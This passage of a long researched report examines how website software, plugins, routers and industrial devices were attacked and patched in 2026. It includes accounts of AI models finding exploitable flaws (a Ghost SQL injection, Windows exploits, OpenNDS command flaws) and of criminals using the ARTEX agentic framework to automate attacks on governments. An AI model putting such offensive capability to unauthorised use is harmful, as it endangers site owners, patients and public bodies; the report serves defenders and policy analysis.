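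Figures on how many sites updated are rough. Security consultant Daniel Card examined about 3,500 WordPress sites and judged that fewer than 15% were still vulnerable. TechCrunch applied that share to all WordPress sites and got about 90 million vulnerable sites, according to Сизов (2026) in *Хакери використовують помилки WordPress, ставлячи під загрозу мільйони вебсайтів*. This is closer to an upper limit than an estimate, because Card's 15% was itself an upper limit and the implied total of 600 million sites probably includes many that nobody maintains.

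According to WordPress statistics cited in the same article, more than 400 million sites ran the affected versions before updating. If the two totals are comparable, about two-thirds of all sites were vulnerable on 17 July and fewer than 15% were by 22 July, so at least three-quarters of the vulnerable sites installed the fix within five days. Few of the company systems in the Qualys data were fixed nearly as quickly.

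Canadian Web Hosting checked thousands of WordPress installations on its shared servers and found that about 5% needed patching. Many were forgotten copies, such as a backup from an old redesign or a site in a trash folder. The normal updater failed on some copies because their databases no longer existed, so staff used a forced update that replaced only WordPress's core files and skipped the database step. Forced updates also missed some well-run organisations, such as the University of Michigan, which warned in *Update WordPress to address security vulnerabilities* that two of its hosting systems would not update automatically.

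### Who was hit

The number of attacks is a poor guide to the number of victims. Wordfence's *WP2Shell WordPress Exploit Technical Analysis and Real Attack Data* (2026) reports more than 11 million blocked attempts, all against the small share of its users who pay. It attributes over 4 million of them to ten internet addresses. Patchstack, which counted only attempts against sites that still had the flaws, recorded 65,000 from more than 1,500 addresses.

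The cloud security company Wiz, in *Exploitation in the Wild of wp2shell*, describes several attackers who broke into self-hosted sites on cloud servers and installed malicious plugins to keep their access. The security company watchTowr counted more than 100 rogue administrator accounts on its decoy sites, according to UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack*. Updating the software does not remove such accounts, so an attacker could still have access to a site whose owner updated late.

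Wordfence's clean-up staff usually see more hacked sites after a serious flaw, but this time they saw no surge. The company sells clean-ups, so it has no obvious reason to play down the damage. But it posted this finding within weeks of the attacks, and owners of neglected sites may not notice an intruder for months, or may never call a security company. Wordfence attributes the lack of a surge to the forced updates, the early blocking, and the discovery of the main flaw only two major releases after it appeared.

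Unusually, the owners who had neglected updates the longest were safe from this attack, because version 6.7 and earlier had neither flaw. Owners who had promptly installed version 7.0 were exposed until the fix arrived. That protection for older sites lasted about a month, until researchers disclosed a flaw in August that affected every version from 4.7, released in 2016, to 7.0.2, according to the University of Toronto's *Security advisory*.

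WordPress fixed the August flaw in versions back to 4.7 and another in September in versions back to 4.8, contrary to Canadian Web Hosting's warning that versions before 6.8 no longer receive security fixes. Many volunteer projects fail to fix old versions as WordPress did, but site owners still had to install the fixes quickly. Attacks on the September flaw intensified within hours of the release, according to *Hackers Exploit Critical WordPress Flaw Just Hours After Patch Release* (Harper, 2026), although attackers could run their own code only on servers with certain settings. In late October, attackers were trying to exploit another newly fixed flaw, according to *Fresh WordPress Vulnerability in Attackers' Crosshairs* (Arghire, 2026).

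Updating WordPress also does not update the software it runs on, including PHP, the programming language it is written in. The hosting company or the site's owner has to update PHP separately. Censys' undated *Why Are WordPress Sites Still Running EOL PHP?* found that over 70% of the WordPress sites it could reach ran outdated versions of PHP.

### Why plugins fare worse

Staff review a plugin when a developer first submits it to WordPress.org, but later versions used to go straight to users. That became a problem when the developers of some well-regarded plugins sold them to a buyer without knowing that the buyer had malicious plans. In June 2026 WordPress began holding new releases for up to 24 hours before automatic updates deliver them, so that people and an AI reviewer can check the changes.

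The 24-hour hold on plugin updates protects sites from malicious updates but also delays genuine fixes. Attackers were probing for the July flaws on the evening of the release. If they moved as fast on a plugin flaw, they would have most of a day to attack sites that rely on automatic updates. The project expects to cut the wait to minutes eventually.

When a plugin's developer never fixes a vulnerability, a firewall that blocks the attack may be the only defence short of removing the plugin. Wordfence gives new blocking rules to paying customers immediately and to free users 30 days later. This delay mattered less in July because the forced update reached most free users. When a plugin has no fix, free users can be exposed for the full 30 days.

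In 2026, attackers used a flaw in Gravity SMTP, an email plugin on about 100,000 sites, to collect the keys that connect those sites to their email services. Wordfence blocked more than 17 million attempts, according to The Next Web's *Hackers are mass-exploiting a Gravity SMTP flaw to steal API keys*. A thief with such a key may be able to send fraudulent messages in the site owner's name, which could also harm the site's customers. The same year, another group automated attacks on known flaws to plant backdoors, or hidden ways back in, on thousands of WordPress sites. The group's own exposed server revealed the operation (Underhill, 2026, *WP-SHELLSTORM Exposed*).

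### Ghost had eleven weeks

Ghost is a free publishing platform with more than 100,000 active installations, and its maker also sells a hosted version. In early 2026 Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic chose it as a target for Claude Opus 4.6 because it had never had a critical flaw that someone could exploit without logging in. Claude found one in 90 minutes, according to HackingPassion.

Anthropic told Ghost's developers about the flaw on 16 February, and they released a fix on 19 February. The flaw's official entry, MITRE's *Ghost has a SQL Injection in its Content API* (2026), became public a day later as CVE-2026-26980. Claude and the maintainers both rated the flaw critical, according to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-69D8H6RP · tryghost/ghost*.

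Carlini demonstrated the attack at a conference in March, and a public exploit appeared on 30 March, according to ThreatCluster's *Critical SQL Injection Vulnerability in Ghost CMS Exploited* (2026). Intertec Systems' *CVE-2026-26980 Ghost Exploited to Hijack 700+ Sites for ClickFix Attacks* dates the first observed attacks to 7 May. That was 77 days after the fix and 38 days after the public exploit.

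The attackers stole each site's administrator key and used it to insert malicious code into published articles. Readers then saw a fake prompt designed to trick them into running malware on their own computers, a technique called ClickFix. By late May researchers had identified more than 700 affected domains, including universities, online media, financial technology firms and personal blogs, according to ThaiCERT's *Critical SQL Injection Vulnerability in Ghost CMS Exploited to Inject Malicious Scripts* (2026). The owners had 77 days to install the fix, but their readers could do nothing to secure the sites and had no way to know which articles were safe.

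Anthropic's search may have made these sites less safe, since the attackers might never have found the flaw without the public notice and exploit. But Opus 4.6 was publicly available, so a criminal could have run the same 90-minute search, and every installation would then have been open to attack with no fix available. Instead, attackers hit about 0.7% of installations in the first weeks, assuming each of the 700 hacked domains was one installation. The disclosure probably helped Ghost's users as a group and hurt those who did not update.

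Owners of Ghost sites had far more time to update than owners of WordPress sites, yet confirmed victims are easier to find among Ghost sites. A likely reason is that WordPress pushed its fix to sites, while people who run their own copy of Ghost generally have to install updates themselves.

### Is website software really a third of the problem?

VulnCheck added 495 flaws to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026. According to *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), a third of them were in content management systems, programs like WordPress and Ghost for building and managing websites. That is a larger share than in earlier years, and most of it comes from WordPress plugins.

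Part of the increase comes from closer observation. Garrity links the rise in exploited flaws since 2024 to Patchstack, Wordfence and WPScan, three companies that began assigning CVE numbers to plugin flaws on a large scale. These counts include only flaws with a CVE number. The companies also run firewalls on customers' sites, where they can see attacks as they happen. Patchstack was the first to report exploitation of 70 of the 495 flaws, and Wordfence of 20.

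A third of the 495 flaws, or 165, were in website software. If that includes all 90 flaws that Patchstack and Wordfence reported first, and nobody else would have noticed them, the share without them would be 75 out of 405, or about 19%. Close observation could therefore explain nearly half of the measured share, but website software would still be a large target without it.

Other lists differ because they rely on different observers. Cisco Talos (2026) found that networking equipment made up 24% of known exploited flaws in its count for the first half of 2026, and it did not single out website software. Talos belongs to a maker of networking equipment, and its figures seem to follow CISA's shorter list. VulnCheck's own decoy machines recorded attacks on 61 of the 495 flaws, and CISA had listed only 12 of those.

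Real attacks also contribute. Australia's cyber agency warned in July of a large campaign against content management systems, and attackers can reach almost any website because websites are open to the public. Still, a third of exploited flaws does not mean a third of the harm, because one flaw in a firewall can give attackers access to a company's whole network, while a flaw in a little-used plugin may expose a few hundred small sites.

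### Does being obscure protect anyone?

Some owners of small products assume that attackers will not bother with software that few people use. A lack of known critical flaws can also be weak evidence that a product is secure, because it may only mean that nobody has searched properly. In Ghost's case, a short search was enough to find a critical flaw.

According to the break-even argument, obscurity protected small products while searches were expensive, and cheap searches weaken that protection. The code of plugins in WordPress's directory has always been public, since the directory requires open-source licences and anyone can download the plugins.

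Software that exists in only one copy is harder to attack. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (2026), Schneier imagines people having AI write a program for a single task and deleting it afterwards. Outside attackers usually could not obtain the code of such "instant software", its flaws would disappear when it was deleted, and an exploit for one owner's program would not work on anyone else's. He expects this variety to favour defenders.

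Suppose that searching one program costs $25, as Kues's search did, and that one search in 20 finds a way in. Each success then costs an average of $500, or 5 cents a site for a plugin on 10,000 sites. An attacker would have to spend the same $500 to break into the bakery's one-off delivery planner, which has only one victim. That expense protects a planner that holds a few addresses, but not an ordering system that stores thousands of customers' card details.

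Schneier sees limits to his own argument. Many such programs will stay in use for years, and owners will share some in public collections, where attackers can study the code. He also thinks the code AI writes today is generally full of flaws, partly because the people who ask for it do not understand security. His example is OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people run on their own computers. Talos found 536 CVE entries that mentioned OpenClaw in the first half of 2026, more than the 452 it found for the rest of the AI field. Once a program like this becomes popular, its flaws become public in large numbers.

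AI-written programs may also be less varied than they look. They often rely on the same free components, so a flaw like Log4Shell can affect thousands of otherwise unrelated programs. If a popular model tends to repeat a mistake, attackers could look for it on many sites without seeing their code. A public website is easier to attack this way than a private spreadsheet because anyone can send the website requests and study the responses.

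Small commercial products often keep their source code secret and give customers only the compiled program. In April, Schneier said he expected AI systems to find flaws in such programs soon. Two months later, Xiao and colleagues reported that, without the source code, Mythos Preview could trigger most of the Windows flaws they tested. But the model started from published fixes, and an unfixed flaw in a small accounting program has no published fix to start from. The tests are therefore stronger evidence against relying on secret code after a fix is published than before.

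There is less evidence about unfixed flaws in closed products. Garrity collected 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI assistance and confirmed attacks on 14 of them. Those 14 included flaws in Microsoft Windows and in products from BeyondTrust, which sells remote-access software. Neither company publishes its source code, but some of the people who found the flaws may have worked for the makers and had access to it, so these cases do not prove that outsiders can find such flaws without the code. They do suggest that keeping code secret will not protect small products for long, because their makers have far less money than Microsoft to find flaws before attackers do.

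AI could help owners more with repairs than with hiding. An owner can ask an AI system to fix a program it wrote for them, and a programmer can do the same for an abandoned program whose source code is public. For abandoned commercial programs, Schneier points out that software makers now control when fixes appear, and that letting customers repair their copies would raise questions of compatibility, liability and the right to repair. Even owners who are free to make repairs need someone to tell them about the flaw, and public lists of flaws won't include a program with one user.

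## What happens to routers, cameras and other devices that are rarely updated?

The owner of a small website can usually log in and install updates, but a router or security camera may have no update button or may no longer receive updates. Since 2016, criminals have built botnets from millions of these devices, often without needing a hard-to-find flaw. Making flaws easier to find therefore matters more for some devices than for others.

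### Why fixes do not arrive

A typical router runs software from several companies. A chip maker supplies the processor with a software kit, usually based on Linux. The device maker adds free components, such as encryption software, and combines everything into firmware, the software built into a device. A brand or an internet provider may then sell the router under its own name. A fix for one component has to pass through each of these companies and finally the owner. Chip makers and device makers tend to neglect a product once they have moved on to a newer one.

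Fixes get lost at every step. If four parties, including the device's owner, each pass on 70% of the fixes they receive, only 24% reach the device. Automatic updates that raise the owner's rate to 95% would increase the share only to 33%, because the other three steps still lose most of the fixes.

Even an attentive manufacturer can be months behind on updates. In early 2026 a customer of the router maker GL.iNet complained on its forum that the firmware for one model still used a version of OpenWrt, a free operating system for routers, from the previous November. OpenWrt had since fixed many flaws. In the thread, *OpenWrt 24.10.6 released*, the company promised newer firmware and said that several of the flaws did not affect its routers because they lacked the relevant components. An outdated device is not always vulnerable, but few owners could tell whether theirs is.

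Manufacturers also tend to stop supporting devices before people throw them away. In a 2025 warning about criminal proxies, the FBI assumed that routers from 2010 or earlier no longer receive updates, and criminals were still finding such routers online. Buyers often cannot learn the end date in advance. In 2024, US Federal Trade Commission staff checked 184 connected products and found that the makers of nearly 89% did not state on their websites how long updates would continue.

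Suppose, as an invented example, that a maker supports a router for five years from its launch and sells it steadily for the first three, and that buyers keep it for eight. The average buyer gets three and a half years of updates, so the router goes without them for 56% of the time it is in use. Someone who buys it at a discount at the end of the third year gets only two years of updates.

Owners rarely notice when an attacker takes over a device. Akamai estimates that two recent botnets, Aisuru and Kimwolf, contained 1 million to 4 million devices. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* puts some attacks by these and two related botnets at about 30 terabits per second. If every device took part, each sent an average of 7.5 to 30 megabits per second, and the lower figure is little more than a few video calls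 use.

AI could write some of the missing fixes, but Schneier on Security points out that AI has a harder time repairing software from outside the process that produces it. Much device software has no security team, and some devices cannot accept updates. Owners of many router models can replace the maker's firmware with OpenWrt, but only if they know it exists and how to install it.

### A fixed component inside unfixed devices

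In March 2026, an Anthropic model found a flaw in the encryption library wolfSSL, CVE-2026-5194, that let an attacker forge certificates, the digital documents that websites and servers present to prove their identity. Anthropic gives the example of a fake bank website that would look genuine to its visitors. A device could similarly be fooled into trusting a fake version of its maker's server. The attacker would also have to steer the victim's connection to the fake server, which makes it harder to attack thousands of homes at once.

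The library's developers acted quickly, acknowledging the report on 26 March, the day it arrived, and releasing a fix on 8 April, according to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl*. The release fixed 22 flaws, and wolfSSL thanked researchers for many good AI-assisted reports. On 13 April the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security told users and administrators to install the update, giving the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10 in its *wolfSSL security advisory (AV26-344)* (2026).

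OpenWrt (2026) published its first full release with the repaired library on 7 May, 29 days after the fix. Anyone could compare the old and new code during that time. But updating quickly can also cause problems. The same release corrected a fault that had broken some encrypted connections, which a recent update to another encryption library had introduced. Owners of a few models had to prepare their devices manually, and OpenWrt did not officially support upgrading directly from version 23.05 or earlier. A router maker that builds on OpenWrt has to adapt and test the new version before its own customers can receive it.

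Fixes can be uneven even within one project, such as the Linux distribution Debian. Debian's *CVE-2026-5194* listed a fixed package for its 2023 release and its development version, but still listed the 2021 and 2025 releases as vulnerable. Debian had classed the flaw as minor for both. A user who had moved to the 2025 release, the newest stable one, was therefore worse off than one who had stayed on the 2023 release and installed its security updates.

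The number of devices at risk is probably far below the billions that use the library, because the flaw matters only in products that also have one of two other types of digital signature switched on. On 19 October, GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database, listed an estimated 0.27% chance that attackers would use the flaw in the next 30 days, lower than for about four in five flaws. Such forecasts rely on records of past attacks, however, and hardly anyone records attacks inside cameras.

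Fixes for other flaws in wolfSSL will reach devices by the same slow route. By 2 November, Anthropic's published list of AI-found flaws contained 13 CVE numbers for the library, and the company warns that a released fix may not be widely installed.

### How botnets get their devices

In 2016 the operators of Mirai, the best-known device botnet, took over cameras, video recorders and routers by trying a short list of factory-set passwords, without needing software flaws. At its peak the botnet had about 600,000 devices. In October that year a flood of traffic from them disrupted Dyn, a company that directs browsers to websites, and made Twitter, Netflix and other sites unreachable for hours. Schneier made his remark to Congress about "invisible pollution" after this attack.

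More recently, criminals have put malware on devices before the customer uses them. BadBox 2.0, a botnet of cheap Android devices such as television boxes, had infected more than 10 million by the time Google sued its operators in July 2025. According to Claremont Graduate University (2025), some devices had the malware when they left the factory, some downloaded it when first switched on, and others received it in an app from an unofficial store.

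In November 2026 Google and its partners dismantled XCPE, a similar botnet of more than 1.3 million television boxes. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) concludes that a manufacturer, Videostrong, built and ran it for profit. Krebs reports in *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) that the malware rented out owners' internet connections and carried out advertising fraud, and that Videostrong also let criminals pay to load their own malware. Buyers could not easily have avoided Videostrong by name, because the research firm Synthient also found its malware in boxes that another Chinese company, Skyworth, sold under the MECOOL brand. That brand had become popular after a YouTube channel with nearly 17 million subscribers endorsed it.

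Aisuru and Kimwolf did use software flaws. Aisuru, which appeared in late 2024, took over routers and cameras with outdated firmware or factory settings. In October 2025 its operators used it to start Kimwolf, which spread through a weakness in residential proxy services. These services are supposed to let customers reach only the public internet through somebody else's home connection. The weakness let them reach other devices in the home, which the router would normally shield. Kimwolf took over millions of television boxes this way.

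| Botnet | Devices | How the operators got them | Would cheaper flaw-finding have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirai, 2016 | About 600,000 | Factory-set passwords | No |
| BadBox 2.0, 2025 | More than 10 million | Malware before sale, at first start or in unofficial apps | No |
| Aisuru and Kimwolf, 2024–2026 | 1 to 4 million | Outdated firmware, factory settings and a flaw in proxy services | Yes, for some devices |
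| XCPE, 2026 | More than 1.3 million | Malware from the manufacturer | No |

The counts are rough. Synthient's founder called the XCPE figure "highly conservative", and infected devices can belong to several botnets at once.

A company that installs malware on television boxes in its own factory doesn't need AI to find flaws in them, and updates can't protect the owners if that same company issues them. Mirai infected devices by trying default passwords, so a different password would have been enough to keep it out.

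Making flaws easier to find matters for devices that arrived without malware and have a decent password. Suppose attackers can reach 1,000 devices in a town. They already control 50 through preinstalled malware, 100 through factory passwords and 150 through known flaws. Nobody has written exploits for the flaws in the other 700. If AI produces exploits that work on a fifth of these, the attackers gain 140 devices, which belong to the more careful buyers, and their total rises from 300 to 440. Kimwolf raises a further worry, because one flaw in a service can remove the protection that home routers gave to millions of devices.

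Botnet operators make money by renting out the devices they have infected. The Justice Department said that the Aisuru botnet had issued more than 200,000 attack commands, and three related botnets, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad, about 116,000 in total, according to Krebs on Security (2026). The attackers often demanded payment, and some victims reported losing tens of thousands of dollars. The operators also sold access to infected devices for other crimes, CyberScoop reports. The skills involved may not be rare, since sources told Krebs that the main suspects were a 22-year-old in Canada and a 15-year-old in Germany.

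Companies also use proxy networks to collect data from websites, including for AI projects, so access to home connections is worth money even when buyers don't use it for crime. Infected XCPE boxes routinely downloaded software from Honeygain, a proxy service whose owner, Oxylabs, had reportedly just been valued at $3.6 billion. Krebs does not report that Oxylabs knew of the malware, and the company did not respond to him.

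### What takedowns achieved

Most takedowns target the servers that send a botnet its orders. This stops the orders for a while, but the infected devices still have the flaw, and a rival operator can take them over.

Kimwolf's history shows the limits of this method. The network company Lumen and its partners disrupted more than 550 control servers of Kimwolf and Aisuru from early October 2025, but Kimwolf had still taken over more than 2 million television boxes by mid-January, according to ThaiCERT's *Kimwolf Botnet Emerges as a Major Threat* (2026). Repairs by proxy services hurt Kimwolf more. After Synthient published the weakness on 2 January 2026, dozens of these services fixed their networks, which required nothing from the owners of the television boxes, and Kimwolf broke up into smaller pieces whose attacks were much easier to manage. New botnets then copied Kimwolf's method and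 competed for the same devices.

In March, American, Canadian and German authorities moved against four botnets, Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad, which together had more than 3 million devices. They seized domains and servers and took action against suspected operators. An earlier American case also targeted both the machines behind Rapper Bot, an attack-for-hire botnet, and the Oregon man whom prosecutors accused of running it (U.S. Justice Department (2025)). Woollacott (2026) reports in *Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control* that by September flooding attacks had become fewer but more intense. She credits the police with the fall and attributes the greater intensity to very large botnets and hijacked cloud servers.

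Proxy networks are harder to shut down because their operators trade with one another. CyberScoop's *Google’s disruption rips millions out of devices out of malicious network* reports that Google's action against IPIDEA, a network based in China, removed millions of devices but impaired only part of its infrastructure. In July the FBI and its partners seized hundreds of domains of another network, NetNut, which Google Threat Intelligence Group estimated had at least 2 million devices. Google's analysts noticed that operators who lose devices buy capacity from competitors and resell it. Removing one network can therefore send its customers to the others.

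The XCPE operation went further up the supply chain. Google took the control servers and domains away from Videostrong, ended its relationship with the company, and closed the gap that had let the malware load after the boxes passed their security tests. Google expects this to cut criminals off from more than 10 million other compromised devices, since many of them relied on the same suppliers. It made that forecast on the day of the takedown, and earlier operations suggest that others will take control of some of those devices.

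### Firewalls, factories and hospitals

A captured television box mostly harms strangers. When the device guards a company's network or controls a machine, its owner can lose much more.

Firewalls and the VPN boxes that let staff connect from outside sit between a company and the internet, so attackers can always reach them. Many cannot run the security software that would catch an intruder on a laptop, and restarting one to update it cuts people off from their work. This helps explain why attackers often target such equipment and why its flaws can go unfixed for months.

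Unlike cheap cameras, these products have makers with money and staff. In May, Anthropic reported that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, a firewall maker with early access to Mythos Preview, contained more than five times as many patches as usual. Skipping such a release is riskier, because attackers can study five times as many fixes. Installing it need not cause five times as many interruptions, since one restart can install many fixes.

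Smaller companies may never learn that such a device has been hacked. Telekom Security's *From Infected Zyxel to Exposed C2* (2026) describes an investigation that began with a small amount of unusual login activity. With a customer's permission, analysts examined a compromised Zyxel network device, which led them to the botnet operator's exposed working files. A customer without a security provider monitoring its logins would probably have missed the activity.

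Attackers can also break in without exploiting a software flaw. In 2021, the criminals who attacked the Colonial fuel pipeline got in through an old VPN account protected only by a password. The company itself then shut down the pipeline. Finding flaws at lower cost would not have made that break-in easier.

Industrial devices inherit flaws the same way home routers do. CERT@VDE, which coordinates flaw reports for makers of industrial equipment, lists 15 flaws in two security routers from the German company Weidmüller. One is in dnsmasq, a small free program that handles address lookups in many routers. OpenWrt fixed that flaw on 14 May 2026, but factories that use the Weidmüller routers need new firmware from Weidmüller. ADS-TEC, another industrial brand, also had to release new firmware to fix flaws in its products, according to another CERT@VDE notice. Anthropic's models have also found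 serious flaws in open62541, a free component that industrial machines use to exchange data.

Even after updated firmware exists, factories and utilities often wait until the next planned shutdown to install it, as companies do with busy servers. If a plant shuts down for maintenance once a year, a fix released at a random time waits six months on average, while an exploit takes one day. During those months, the plant's main protection is the separation between its machines and the internet. Schneier suggests that AI could help by screening incoming traffic and blocking attacks before they reach old software.

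In hospitals, the person at risk often neither owns nor updates the device, as with the NHS's old MRI scanners. A hospital can protect such a scanner by disconnecting it from the network, but sharing images with doctors then takes longer. Forescout, a security company that sells tools for monitoring medical and industrial devices, advises organisations to give these devices urgent attention because they are often unpatched and unmanaged.

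Malware can also reach patients' homes. Google found XCPE in telehealth devices, which patients use to communicate with doctors or send them measurements. Krebs mentions no harm to a patient, and the malware's known purposes were proxies and advertising fraud. But Videostrong let its customers load modules of their choice, so a customer could have used the same access to collect medical data or disable the device.

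### Is AI being used against firmware?

There is little evidence that criminals use AI to find flaws in these devices. Krebs's accounts of the Kimwolf and XCPE botnets describe no such use, and neither botnet needed it. A test that Forescout ran in 2026 gives better evidence that AI could find such flaws.

Forescout tested eight AI models on OpenNDS, free software that many routers and Wi-Fi access points use to show guests a login page. It first gave the models an older version that its researchers had already searched by hand, after removing some of the code with easier flaws. Each model had five attempts to find a flaw that would let an attacker take control. Three of the eight succeeded at least once. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in three of its five attempts, and one of the flaws it found was one that the researchers had missed and that was still in the latest version.

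The researchers then ran a more elaborate system on the latest version. It raised 72 alerts and discarded 66 of them itself. Another AI agent tested the remaining six on a running copy and confirmed two as real flaws. A further workflow found one more. Including the one from the first test, this made four new flaws, three of which could let an attacker run commands on the device.

Cheap models did worse. Of the five open-weight models, only DeepSeek found a real flaw, in one of five attempts, and the others produced only false alarms. But these models were from early 2026, and an attacker who can test each alert automatically can tolerate many false alarms.

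The test was also easier than attacking most firmware because OpenNDS's source code is public. For a closed-source device, an attacker first has to extract the compiled firmware or download it from the maker's update page. Mythos Preview also started from compiled files when it wrote its Windows exploits, but it had published fixes and a running copy to test on.

Getting a working unit to test exploits on may be the main obstacle to attacking expensive equipment. An attacker can buy a popular camera for $40 and spread the cost over every camera of that model in the world. A hospital scanner can cost more than a million dollars, and an industrial controller is of little use for testing without the machinery around it. Criminals looking for profit are therefore likely to use AI on consumer devices first, while states, which can afford test equipment, have more reason to work on the rest.

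## Has the expected wave of attacks arrived?

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expected AI to bring more attacks and a rush of software updates. Its technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, told organisations to prepare for this "patch wave" and warned that AI tools in skilled hands made mass exploitation more likely, according to The Record.

The updates have arrived. VulnCheck counted 93,450 new CVE entries in 2026 by 9 November. Its first-half figures imply that about 35,000 of these appeared by the end of June, so the average monthly pace since then has been more than double that of the first half. The Linux kernel project alone fixed more than a thousand flaws in October, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

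Attacks are harder to count. The main public figures on attacks hardly changed in the first half of 2026. Since September, agencies in several countries have described a sharp rise, but most have published no numbers.

### Little change by the summer

VulnCheck added 495 flaws to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026, 10% more than in the previous six months. The number of published flaws grew by 45% over the same period, so the ratio of newly exploited flaws to newly published ones fell to 1.4%. Based on the two growth rates, the ratio was about 1.8% in the second half of 2025, and it peaked at 2.7% in the second half of 2023. Garrity, who compiled the figures, judged that AI-assisted discovery had so far had a "real but modest" impact.

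The falling ratio is weak evidence that owners are safer. It fell because researchers published many more flaws, and publishing a flaw that nobody attacks lowers the ratio without protecting anyone. The number of flaws that attackers exploited still rose. Garrity also cautions that attackers often start exploiting a flaw months or years after its publication, so they may yet exploit more of the newly published ones.

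AI-found flaws seemed no more dangerous than others. Attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 in Garrity's collection, or 1.3%, which he considers roughly the same as the overall rate of 1.4%. But the overall rate includes old flaws that attackers took up late. Attackers used only about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, or about 0.6% of those published in the half-year. At that rate, they would have used about six of the 1,061. The comparison is rough, because some of the 1,061, such as the Ghost flaw, had been public for much longer than 31 days. It therefore does not show that AI-found flaws are more dangerous. By November, VulnCheck knew of attacks on two of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic, about as many as expected at the 0.6% rate.

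The two groups of AI-found flaws can't show what attackers do with AI, because they include only flaws that somebody reported and got credit for. Defenders usually had a chance to fix these first. If a criminal finds a flaw with AI and uses it, the flaw appears on VulnCheck's list without any sign that AI was involved. The same is true when an AI system writes an exploit for a flaw that a person found. The low rates are better evidence that reporting flaws early protects people, at least those who install the fixes.

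Other mid-year evidence also showed no surge in attacks, or was too old to show one. At the 2026 CYBERUK conference, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said the agency was handling four nationally significant incidents a week, about the same as the previous October. He traced most of them to foreign governments, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). Verizon found that 31% of breaches began with an exploited flaw, but its data end in October 2025, before models could write serious exploits.

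### What a count of flaws leaves out

VulnCheck counts a flaw once, whether attackers use it against ten organisations or ten thousand. Suppose attackers use 450 flaws in one half-year, against an average of 100 victims each, and 495 flaws in the next, against an average of 300 each. The count of flaws rises by 10%, while the number of victims more than triples, from 45,000 to 148,500. Automation could produce this pattern by making it easier to try each known flaw on more targets.

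The list also leaves out weaknesses that have no CVE number. If a company leaves a password in a public file or gives an account more access than it needs, the mistake is specific to that company and no software maker can issue a fix. Attackers could exploit thousands of such mistakes without any of them appearing on the list.

As with website plugins, the count also depends on who is looking for attacks. Seventy-nine sources were each the first to report attacks on at least one of the 495 flaws. CISA was first for only 19, while CrowdSec and the Shadowserver Foundation, which both collect attack data from many networks, were first for a combined 121.

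The list is more useful for showing which products attackers target. Website software accounts for a third of the flaws, followed by firewalls and other equipment at the edge of a network with 68, operating systems with 44 and server software with 40, according to Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*. Another 28 were in AI products, many of them open-source tools for building models or connecting them to company data. Attackers exploited one of these, Langflow, to steal login details and install programs that mine cryptocurrency. A small firm that sets up such a tool to save work may be adding a server that it needs to update quickly.

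### The warnings since September

Most of the autumn's warnings involve ARTEX, an open-source AI system for authorised break-in tests. Its developers released it in July, and the FBI dates its malicious use to at least August, according to ThreatRoundup (2026). The code-hosting site GitHub removed it on 8 October. A count of ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between 1 June and 24 November reached 8,427, of which 7,596 first appeared after the removal. Some belong to researchers and professional testers, so the total is not a count of attackers, but it shows that the tool kept spreading after GitHub removed it.

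The NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September in NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), which it published on 24 November. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) followed a week later, and FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) on 5 December. ("Super intelligence" is the term that US agencies now use for AI, under a presidential order.) The three agencies describe the victims and the methods in similar terms:

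| Agency | Who the attackers targeted | How they attacked |
|---|---|---|
| NCSC | Organisations in several sectors | Known weaknesses in internet-facing services, tried in quick succession |
| CISA | US federal civilian agencies, state, local and tribal governments, and operators of critical infrastructure | The same flaws and methods as before, against more organisations |
| FBI | Government, law enforcement and other critical infrastructure worldwide | Web applications, login pages and cloud systems, often with guessed or stolen passwords |

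None of the three gives the number or size of the victims. A CISA spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies attackers had breached with these tools (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*). Similar alerts came from Switzerland, Italy and Germany (Otto, 2026, *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*).

*UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some attacks on British organisations caused downtime, while others gave intruders a foothold for later use. The NCSC, quoted in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), says attackers' costs fell mainly because they could combine free tools like ARTEX with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. It also says good basic security would have prevented nearly everything it saw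 and, like Google, considers the tools easy to detect for now.

The NCSC's November statements seem to conflict. On 3 November, Martin reported that officials had seen no rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly found flaws. Three weeks later, the agency described an increase in attacks that had begun in September. Delay may explain part of this, since victims often take weeks to notice and report an intrusion. The rest of the explanation is probably that the new attacks did not depend on the newly found flaws. The NCSC stresses that none of the weaknesses were new, and Whitehouse's mid-November *CTO at NCSC Summary* (2026) describes them as unsophisticated and well understood. The FBI likewise warns that AI-run attacks quickly combine several minor configuration errors to gain administrator control.

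The autumn attacks, as the agencies describe them, mostly exploited mistakes that only the system's owner could correct. Mozilla and Microsoft can search their code before attackers do, and Glasswing partners had a head start of months, but neither helps a council that left an old supplier portal online with a weak password. Much of the past year's investment in finding and fixing software flaws was therefore irrelevant to these victims.

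### What Japan's 830 reports measure

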